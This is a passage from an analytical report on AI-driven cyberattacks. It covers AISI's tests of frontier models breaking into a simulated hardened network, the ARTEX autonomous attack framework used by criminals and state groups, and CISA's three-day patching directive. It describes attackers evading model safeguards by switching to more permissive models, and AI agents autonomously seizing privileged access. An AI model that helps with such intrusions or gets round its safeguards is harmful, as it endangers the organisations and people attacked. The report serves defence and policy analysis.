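The models also benefited from a set-up error, which let them reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying this amounted to starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could get past a company's outer defences, which the firewall rules in Cyber Essentials cover, and more about what happens after an intruder gets in through an employee's laptop or a neglected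 server.

Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of a content gap inside the network, but it does not reliably test full compliance. A rerun with current updates, Credential Guard switched on and the set-up error corrected would be a much better test. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to run separate tests starting from outside and inside it.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones. Sol never solved Zero Energy, which is some evidence that hardening works. The two ranges differ in too many ways to credit any one measure, but Zero Energy's better protection may well have stopped Sol. If so, that protection failed against Sol's successors within a few months.

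### NCSC's reading of the result

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, urged organisations to reassess their defences. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that NCSC sees particular risk for organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, NCSC's more demanding framework for important organisations.

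Haigh argued that the necessary "tools, standards and frameworks" already exist and that the urgency of applying and checking them is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. NCSC thus sees mainly gaps in adoption and assurance. That is plausible for the many companies with weaker protection than Zero Energy. It is harder to reconcile with NCSC's own advice to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours, because Cyber Essentials allows companies 14 days.

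AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop OpenAI's models from helping with attacks. An attacker using the public version would have to get around them and avoid OpenAI's monitoring. These obstacles may not hold attackers back for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. NCSC puts such models 4 to 6 months behind the frontier and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. On The Last Ones, the lag was about seven months, according to The Decoder. Some open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though a cheaper run does not necessarily succeed.

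### Would anyone have noticed?

Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. This makes it a fair test of Cyber Essentials, which does not require anyone to watch the network, but only a partial test of the NIST framework, because two of its six functions are detecting attacks and responding to them.

A response from security staff could make a large difference. If an attack began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours, the attacker would have control by about 9:30 on Saturday morning. A company whose security staff work office hours would find out on Monday at the earliest, while one with a night shift would have most of the night to notice an alert and disconnect the affected computers. If the attack were as quick as the fastest run, the night shift would have until about 11:20 p.m.

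NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, but AISI's results don't show whether they would be. The security company Irregular also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, working with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals show a large gain in attacking skill, but they don't measure whether defenders would notice an attack. If models improve faster at breaking in than at hiding, monitoring will stay useful for longer than measures that only try to keep attackers out.

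GPT-6 Astra left 140 of Irregular's challenges unsolved, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean it can defeat every target. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy's updates were out of date and some of its protections were switched off. A company told that AI can defeat hardened networks should ask which protections were running.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, neither of which Zero Energy had. RAND's researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. Cleaning up after an intrusion may therefore matter more than it used to, because whatever one attacker leaves behind can help the next.

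### What a range can show about real companies

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs against the Zero Energy network, which is convincing evidence that it can attack this network reliably. If its true success rate there were 75%, it would win all 12 runs only about 3% of the time. But because every run used the same network, the result doesn't show how many companies are vulnerable.

The Zero Energy network is also unusual because it is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have. The lack of old systems and users probably made the attack harder than a real one, since old systems often have known weaknesses and users can be deceived. The network's small size may have made the attack easier, because the attacker had less to search through. NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks is sensible,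 but nobody has measured this.

The results may also understate the models' abilities. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person directing the model could all produce better results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though AI-assisted human attackers may be the more common threat for some time.

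### Testing one measure at a time

These tests don't show how much any single framework measure helps, because AISI changed many things at once between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. A trial could isolate one measure by running the same model, with the same budget and starting point, against two copies of a network that differ only in that measure. To test patch deadlines, for example, one copy could be 3 days behind on updates and the other 14 days behind. Researchers would repeat the trial with updates from several months, because the difference depends on which flaws vendors fixed in between.

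Success rates alone would be a crude way to compare the copies. If a model succeeded in all 12 runs against one copy, it would have to fail in at least 5 of 12 against the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Time to compromise could show differences that success rates miss. A measure that lengthened every attack from 15 hours to 60 would leave the success rate at 100% but give defenders almost two extra days.

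That extra time helps only if someone uses it, so a better trial would compare four versions of the network: one with fast patching, one with a security team on duty, one with both and one with neither. Twelve runs on each, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, would come to about $8,000 in model usage. The security team would cost far more, and it could not be told when an attack was coming, because it would then be more alert than a real team on an ordinary night. Researchers would also have to mix in harmless activity and count false alarms, because a team could stop the attacks by disconnecting every suspicious computer, but this would also stop much of the company's work.

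## The attacks of autumn 2026 with autonomous penetration-testing tools

While AISI was testing the strongest models on simulated networks, criminals and state hackers were breaking into real networks with much cheaper AI. On 24 November 2026, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned organisations about attackers who use AI tools that anyone can download. Organisations in several sectors had reported such attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the attacks took down some services and breached some systems, and that the attackers used cheap open models or bought model access from illegal resellers.

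### How ARTEX works

NCSC uses the term "agentic offensive frameworks" for autonomous attack tools, in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses with little human direction. These tools are unrelated to security frameworks such as ISO 27001. They began as aids to penetration testing, in which a company lets someone attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

A developer called Autumn-27 released the best-known tool, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The operator gives it a target and a goal. A model splits the goal into objectives that the software can check, and "planner" and "worker" agents study the target and attack it. A "reporter" agent sends back the results with instructions for repeating the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its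 own. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) lists Claude, GPT and DeepSeek among the models that operators can connect to it.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, a day after the security firm CrowdStrike reported that attackers had used it in an attack on South Korean banks. Other people had already copied it, and the monitoring firm Infrawatch has since found more than 130 variants.

Another security firm, Check Point, got an unusually close look at the attackers because the operators of ten ARTEX installations had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign in which agents produced 400,791 messages from 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator. The agents found serious vulnerabilities but earned the attacker nothing, and they sometimes mistook a server's successful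 reply for a successful theft. The ten installations most often used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The only model whose safeguards Check Point saw intervene was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator using it switched to more permissive Chinese models.

### The FBI's warning and the known attacks

The FBI had warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, chip makers and others. Some had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", as Phillips (2026) reports in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*. Privileged access lets an intruder do things ordinary users can't, such as change security settings.

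In South Korea, an attacker stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The attacker got in through one bank's loan-inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). In October, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, used ARTEX against customers of the IT management company ConnectWise. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group tried to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments and that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 of them as compromised.

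That is a confirmed success rate of about 7%, and some campaigns did worse. In a July report on a campaign that used DeepSeek with a different tool, Palo Alto Networks' research team confirmed only three successes among more than 460 targets, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Accounts differ widely on how many targets the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda breached. iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200 targeted, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breached targets.

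A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. Check Point found attackers running large campaigns for a few hundred dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign that cost its operators even less, because they used stolen access keys for AI models to pay for the search for more keys.

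### What the server counts measure

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 hosts running autonomous attack tools. A host is a computer on the internet, and one host can run several services. The count measures installations, so it doesn't show how many attacks took place or succeeded. Some operators may be security testers working with permission, but scans from outside also miss installations behind a firewall.

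A more detailed count by the security firm Censys, for ARTEX alone, found 1,465 hosts. About 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, so they may belong to very few operators. Another 155 or so also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. This doesn't reliably distinguish criminals from legitimate testers, because testers use some of that software too, and a careful criminal could keep it on a separate machine.

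Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, after the developer had withdrawn the code, so the withdrawal evidently did not stop the code from spreading.

### Weaknesses that have no patch

According to the NCSC, the attackers mostly used default or leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that they did not exploit new memory-corruption bugs or known flaws the victims had not patched.

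Patch deadlines don't cover such weaknesses. If a developer accidentally publishes a password for the company's cloud storage, no vendor will issue a patch and the mistake won't get a CVE number, so neither a 3-day nor a 14-day deadline starts. The password works until someone notices and changes it. In one attack that Microsoft observed, an AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

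Patching still matters, because NCSC's description does not fit every campaign. Check Point saw agents exploit flaws that let them run their own code on a victim's server, and the attacker in the July campaign had an agent search for known CVEs when its first attempts failed. *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that security chiefs at a private briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also described break-ins through vulnerabilities in other companies' products. Its publisher, Fastly, sells defences against such attacks. Leaked passwords may be the easiest thing for attackers to try first.

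Baseline frameworks also don't always cover "familiar" weaknesses. Cyber Essentials requires companies to change default passwords, so a break-in through a default password reflects an adoption gap. But many API weaknesses are in custom-built web applications, which the scheme excludes, so break-ins through them reflect a content gap.

### NCSC's eight recommendations

NCSC responded with eight recommendations. About half restate measures that baseline frameworks already contain.

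| NCSC's recommendation | Already in baseline frameworks? |
|---|---|
| Keep track of internet-facing systems, and probe them regularly | Mostly, though not always the probing |
| Close off services that outsiders don't need, and harden the rest | Yes |
| Log activity in enough detail to recognise AI agents, and keep error messages uninformative | Usually not; some require general logging |
| Find and fix vulnerabilities and misconfigurations in internet-facing systems | Yes |
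| Use "bot challenges" to keep automated tools out of important services | Usually not |
| Limit the rate of requests from each account, API token or session | Usually not, apart from limits on password guesses |
| Restrict bulk sign-ups, and protect accounts with strong authentication and access controls | The account protections, but usually not the sign-up limits |
| Plant decoy credentials and other tripwires | Usually not |

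Existing limits on password guesses may not stop automated attacks like Storm-0940's on Microsoft 365 accounts. The group used password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, and reached 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute. The Cyber Essentials limit works out at two guesses a minute on each account, so an attacker could spread 2,900 attempts a minute over 1,450 accounts without exceeding it. A limit on all attempts from one source would help, but Microsoft notes that ARTEX users can change their source addresses. A second login factor is a better defence against spraying because an attacker can't get in with a correct password alone.

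Decoys work particularly well against these attackers. A company might leave a fake database password in a file that no employee has reason to open, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. NCSC says the current tools interact with almost everything they find, whereas a cautious human intruder might leave the password alone. CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys only in September, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes decoys as an addition to existing defences.

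This advantage may not last. NCSC says the tools "trade stealth for speed", but that developers may build quieter ones. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it in time. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to switch off a business system takes an hour. That delay would leave time to interrupt a three-hour intrusion, but not to stop the five-minute theft.

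### Do the foundations still work?

NCSC concludes that organisations should put basic security first, including the measures in Cyber Essentials. CISA came to much the same view on 30 November, after responding to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies and other US organisations. CISA said the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. It did not name the agencies or say how many incidents there were, so outsiders can't check which basic measures the victims had in place.

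NCSC's Annual Review 2026 seems to support the argument. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) also states that NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The year before, it had 1,727 reports, 429 that needed support and 204 that were nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

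The drop in serious incidents is some evidence against the idea that AI had already overwhelmed British defences. But the review covers the year to 31 August, so it leaves out the attacks that organisations began reporting in September. At the review's launch on 3 November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Professional Security, 2026).

The 88% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how attackers got in, not whether basic measures would have stopped them. Exploiting a zero-day in a company's website and exploiting a flaw for which a patch has been available for two years both count as attacks on a public-facing application. If every attacker switched to zero-days found by a frontier model, the share of incidents starting by the four routes might not change.

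The autumn attacks are better evidence for basic security measures, since changing a leaked password or closing an unneeded service would have blocked many of them. But they mainly show what attackers can do with cheap models, and this is true even of the state groups. Microsoft has seen Salt Typhoon, which broke into at least eight US telecoms companies, using ARTEX too. A company that had only fixed its passwords would have little protection against the models that broke into AISI's hardened test network. ARTEX is also easy to upgrade, because operators can connect open models to it when those models catch up with Astra.

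Even against today's tools, companies may need to apply basic security measures much more widely than before. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was limited, whereas AI agents can closely examine even an old API or a forgotten web address. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and staff tools. This is a problem for frameworks that let an organisation set priorities by its own risk assessment. A company could reasonably have rated an obscure supplier portal as low-risk when few attackers would bother with it, and an auditor could have accepted that rating. Roth recommends withdrawing such services unless people really need them.

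Defenders can use AI to search for the same mistakes. AISI tried this on its own live systems, and several models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed, including misconfigurations. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month-long British government exercise in which staff at nine organisations used AI to identify 407 weaknesses. Model usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control, and the cost excludes the time people spent checking and fixing them. Even so, at that price many organisations could afford to search for misconfigurations far more often than once a year.

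## The US directive that set a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which shortened the US government's deadlines for fixing the most dangerous published flaws. From 7 December, federal agencies have three days to deal with these flaws but can put off many other repairs. The deadlines address one way attackers get in, but they would have done little against the leaked passwords and misconfigured systems exploited in autumn 2026.

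US law requires federal civilian agencies to follow CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), but the directive does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security the week before, and CISA officials had described the directive as one of the order's first results, according to Federal News Network.

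### The deadlines it replaced

In 2015, agencies had 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02* cut this to 15 days in 2019 and allowed 30 days for flaws in the next severity class, "high". It used CVSS scores to sort flaws into these classes and counted the deadlines from when CISA's scanners first detected each flaw.

In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the KEV catalogue and legally required federal agencies to fix the flaws listed in it. Agencies normally had two weeks from the listing to fix a flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. To be listed, a flaw needed a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

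CISA could set a shorter deadline for a grave risk, and sometimes did. On the day the new directive came out, the security firm runZero counted 31 catalogue entries with a three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue and now works for runZero, wrote that the reason for these short deadlines had always been "a little mysterious". The new directive replaces case-by-case decisions with published criteria.

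CISA made the change mainly because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cyber security, told reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously. Weeks were already too long before frontier AI. According to CISA's 2021 directive, attackers used half of known exploited flaws within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. Even a three-day deadline running from disclosure would have come too late to prevent the first attacks on half of these flaws. It could still have protected many agencies, because attackers usually use a new exploit on someone else first.

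The directive also responds to the volume of flaws. Organisations were fully fixing only about a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, and CISA hopes that agencies will patch the urgent ones faster if they can leave the rest for later.

### The decision table

An agency finds its deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions about a flaw and the system that contains it. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines them as follows:

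- **Is the system publicly exposed?** It is if untrusted people, or people who haven't logged in, can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?**
- **Can attackers automate the attack?** They must be able to do so reliably for the whole sequence of finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it.
- **Does the exploit give total control?** It does if the attacker can make the software do anything, or can read all the information on the system. Anything less counts as partial.

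The directive's table has 16 rows, one for each combination of answers. This grid contains the same 16 results:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |
| **Not exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
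| **Exposed, not in KEV** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Not exposed, not in KEV** | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

"Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, so there is no fixed date.

The table shows that a flaw gets the three-day deadline if it meets any three of the four conditions. Press reports differ on whether three are enough or all four are required. Those that mention four, such as CyberScoop's, correctly describe one three-day case but not the full rule. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, also writes that the deadline applies to flaws that meet all four conditions, although the article's own table matches the one above.

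A KEV listing alone gives an agency a 14-day deadline, while exposure or automation alone gives it 60 days. Total control alone does not affect the deadline. CISA thus gives known attacks much more weight than the damage a flaw could do in theory.

The deadline can also change if an agency takes the affected system off the internet. If a flaw in the catalogue gives attackers total control of an exposed system but they can't automate the attack, the agency has three days, or 14 if it disconnects the system. If they can automate the attack, disconnecting the system doesn't extend the deadline.

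CISA says it publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and control for every CVE, so agencies would only have to work out whether their own systems are exposed. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells ratings with wider coverage and so benefits from drawing attention to the gap. Still, an agency with an unrated flaw has to judge for itself whether attackers could automate the exploit, and a mistake could lead it to apply a 14-day deadline instead of a 3-day one.

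### Two invented flaws

An agency might have a flaw in its internal records archive with a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, because an attacker who exploits it gains total control. But only staff can reach the archive, and the attacker would have to trick an administrator into opening a particular page, so CISA rates the attack as not automatable. Nobody has reported an attack. The agency can therefore leave the flaw until the next upgrade, which might be a year away.

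The same agency's public website for grant applications has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5. The flaw lets a stranger read and change some applications, but not take over the site. Attackers can automate the whole attack, and CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue. The agency has three days to fix it. The 2019 directive would have set no deadline for a flaw with this score, and the 2021 directive would normally have allowed two weeks.

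The deadline for fixing the archive's flaw could change even if the flaw's score stayed the same. If the agency put the archive on the internet so that staff could use it from home, it would have 14 days to fix the flaw. If CISA then listed the flaw, the agency would have three days and would also need to check for intruders.

Like CVSS, the table rates each flaw separately. An attacker could use the website flaw to insert a link into an application, and the link could exploit the archive flaw when an administrator opened it. Fixing the website within three days would block this route, but the archive would stay vulnerable to anyone who found another way to get a link to an administrator.

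### What AI does to the automation question

Autonomous attack tools such as ARTEX are designed to automate the steps that CISA asks about, from finding targets to exploiting them. A flaw that once took a skilled person to exploit at every target may therefore become automatable, though the flaw itself has not changed. Ratings CISA published before such tools spread may already be out of date.

In the table, "next upgrade" appears only in the columns for flaws that attackers can't automate, so if AI made every exploit automatable, agencies could no longer defer any flaw to the next upgrade. The archive in the example would need a fix within 60 days. The deadline for an exposed flaw that gave total control would drop from 14 days to three, even if CISA had not listed the flaw.

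So the table can accommodate better AI without a change in its rules, as long as someone updates the ratings. But agencies would then have much more work to do under the directive, and they would lose the time that CISA expects them to save by deferring repairs. According to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026), CISA will review the timelines every fiscal year, so it could adjust them if that happened.

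### Checking for intruders

The directive requires "forensic triage", a quick check for signs of a break-in, when a flaw is in the catalogue, gives an attacker total control, and is either exposed or automatable. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says the check applies to every listed flaw that gives total control, but the table does not require it if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable.

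CISA's guidance recommends a timetable for the check, which Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, sets out. All times run from the moment CISA lists the flaw:

| Time after listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the check applies, call in the response team and set up communications that don't depend on the affected systems |
| 2 to 24 hours | Copy evidence, starting with data that disappears when a computer is switched off, then install critical patches |
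| 6 to 24 hours | Begin to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence |
| 24 to 48 hours | Examine the evidence for stolen data, misused accounts and ways for the attacker to return |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report on the findings and next steps |

Collecting evidence before patching is sensible, because installing a patch often means restarting the computer, which can erase the best evidence of an intrusion. But this order also leaves the flaw open for longer.

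The timetable is demanding for an agency that works office hours. If CISA listed a flaw at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the agency would need to assess it by 7 p.m. and have most of the evidence by Saturday afternoon. The timetable is still slow compared with the fastest attacks, since some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours. An attack that started when CISA listed the flaw could get that far before the agency began to contain it, so the check is better at finding intruders than at stopping them.

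The requirement to check for intruders also depends on CISA knowing about the attacks. An exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control gets a three-day deadline even if CISA hasn't listed it, but the affected agency doesn't have to check for intruders. If attackers had already exploited the flaw unnoticed, that agency could patch it on time and still leave them in its systems.

### The trial at one agency

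Before issuing the directive, CISA analysed the vulnerabilities at one large, unnamed agency. About 1% fell into the three-day class, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* presents these as figures for federal agencies in general, but Federal News Network and CyberScoop both say they come from one agency.

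One per cent can still be a lot of work. According to Tenable, CISA counted instances of vulnerabilities, so the same flaw on a thousand laptops would count a thousand times. An agency with 300,000 instances would have 3,000 in the three-day class. However, Qualys, which sells patching software, says in *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) that most high-risk instances are on less critical devices such as staff computers, which software can patch automatically.

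Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, which is compatible with CISA's 1%. Flaws in the KEV catalogue are a small share of all flaws, so even if many of them got three-day deadlines, they could still be a small part of an agency's total. But the trial came before the number of newly exploited flaws rose sharply in the second half of 2026, so the share may well be higher now.

### Why not 24 hours?

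Butera said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because three days is fast and agencies will be able to meet it. Like the NCSC's 14 days, the figure depends partly on what defenders can manage, so it is not an estimate of how long it is safe to wait.

If agencies met a 24-hour deadline, they would be exposed to a flaw for up to two thirds less time after it was listed in the catalogue. If most missed the deadline, they might patch no faster than under a three-day one, and they would have less time to test whether a patch breaks something important.

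### Can agencies meet the deadline?

Beardsley supports faster patching but is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. The Trump administration has also cut agencies' staff and funding.

CISA replies that it discussed the new time frames with a few agencies in advance, gave all of them 180 days to prepare and can help them check for intruders. It also hopes that the directive will not create extra work overall, because agencies can defer so many repairs. But deferring a repair saves time only if the agency would otherwise have made it, and the staff whose time is saved may not be the ones needed for the urgent work.

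Patching speed also depends on the type of system. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* reports that it takes 36 days to fix half of the flaws in Windows systems and 369 days for network appliances. These appliances include firewalls and remote-access gateways, which tend to get the shortest deadlines because they often face the internet. An agency that patches its laptops automatically could therefore still be far from ready to meet those deadlines.

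Earlier directives did change how agencies behaved. CISA reported that the number of critical flaws older than 30 days fell substantially after its 2015 directive. The 2019 directive added pressure on agencies that missed deadlines by giving them three working days to complete a plan for their overdue repairs and allowing CISA to take the matter to their senior leaders. Such pressure may make agencies faster without getting all of them to meet a three-day deadline.

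### Flaws with no listing or no patch

The KEV catalogue is designed to list flaws only after attackers have used them, and it misses many of those flaws, as VulnCheck's bait machines showed. CISA says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence of attacks, but that evidence may take a long time to arrive.

The new directive deals with part of this problem. Under the 2021 directive, a flaw had no KEV deadline until CISA listed it. Now an agency has three days to fix an exposed flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control, whether or not anyone has seen an attack. It has 14 days if the exposed flaw meets only one of those two conditions. A late listing therefore mainly hurts agencies with flaws that look less dangerous than they are.

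The deadline is harder to meet when a flaw has no patch, and Wiley Rein objects that CISA's guidance does not address this case. Dawson (2026), in *Three days to remediate*, adds that the three days start when CISA lists the flaw or when an agency finds and records it, whichever comes first, even if the vendor has not released a patch. If this reading is right, the deadline could pass before the agency has a patch to install. Dawson works for CIQ, a Linux company that sells protection for the period before a patch is available.

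CISA's 2021 criteria reduce this risk by requiring a clear remedy before CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue, though the remedy may be a workaround. Qualys points out that agencies can also isolate a system or uninstall the vulnerable software. The 2021 directive required agencies to take a system off their network if they could not fix a listed flaw in time.

Disconnecting a system is effective but can be disruptive. An agency might readily switch off an old file server for a week, but switching off the website through which people claim benefits could do more harm than many attacks would. Under the directive, agencies can therefore still act against a published flaw that has no patch, but all their options may be bad.

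### Less urgency inside the network

The directive sets its tightest deadlines mainly for the edge of the network. CISA explains that attackers already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak configurations rather than flaws in products, as quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). It recommends secure configuration, separation between parts of the network and login methods that resist phishing.

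The autumn attacks support this, since NCSC found that the attackers relied mostly on passwords and misconfigurations. But CISA's reasoning is based on what attackers have done so far. Human intruders may have avoided software flaws inside a network because passwords were easier, and an AI agent that can easily find and exploit flaws has less reason to avoid them. AISI's tests on Zero Energy show that frontier models can take over a fairly well-separated network from inside. If unpatched flaws helped them, leaving internal flaws until the next upgrade is riskier than CISA assumes.

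The edge of the network isn't always clear, either. Beardsley asks whether a system behind a firewall becomes "publicly exposed" when someone discovers a flaw that makes the firewall let everything through. Beardsley thinks it should count as exposed if attackers are using the flaw, but is less sure if nobody has seen an attack. Agencies decide such cases themselves, and one that interprets "not exposed" generously can get 14 days instead of three. This creates an assurance gap, because an agency could report that it met every deadline when it had set some of them too late.

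### Signs of readiness before 7 December

There is little public evidence on whether agencies are ready, and some of it is discouraging. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their systems. CISA had ordered agencies to unblock its scanners in 2019, so some had either ignored the order or let the blocks return. CISA's central dashboard also depends on agencies to update it. Those that don't report automatically must now send CISA a list of their reachable systems every seven days, while the shortest patch deadline is three days.

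CISA was already demanding fast repairs before December. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an urgent order about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The order was useful practice, but CISA doesn't appear to have published how many agencies met the deadline. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether Beardsley or Butera is right. The best test after 7 December would be the share of flaws with a three-day deadline that each agency fixes on time, alongside the results of CISA's own scans.

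### Cloud suppliers and other organisations

The directive's effects on cloud companies are clearer. Many federal systems run on commercial cloud services, which need a certificate from a government programme called FedRAMP. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on vulnerabilities would become mandatory on 7 December 2026. It had planned to introduce them in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Companies that aren't ready by December will lose their certificates unless they comply by 7 March 2027, under a corrective plan that every agency will hear about.

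FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most of its certified services rely on are not enough, since a month is about ten times as long as the shortest patch deadline of three days. The new rules also require companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a better default than CISA's when autonomous attack tools are spreading. Using it in CISA's table would remove the "next upgrade" option for any flaw without such evidence.

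The FedRAMP rules are more flexible in other ways. A company can depart from the deadlines for KEV flaws if it has valid technical reasons. Instead of fully repairing other flaws, it can make them impossible to reach from the internet or to exploit automatically. But the threat of losing a certificate gives cloud companies a stronger incentive to comply than agencies had under the 2021 directive, which did not penalise missed deadlines.

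CISA also encourages state governments, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies to adopt the same approach. Garrity told CyberScoop that India and the UK have issued similar guidance. But Erik Nost, an analyst at Forrester, warns in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that usually only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet the new deadlines. Theresa Lanowitz of the research firm Omdia suggests that organisations without enough staff hire outside help.

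A small company could still follow the directive's order of priority without committing to its deadlines. The KEV catalogue is free and public, and the company probably has few systems exposed to the internet. If it can fix only five flaws this week, CISA's table is a better guide to choosing them than a list sorted by CVSS score.

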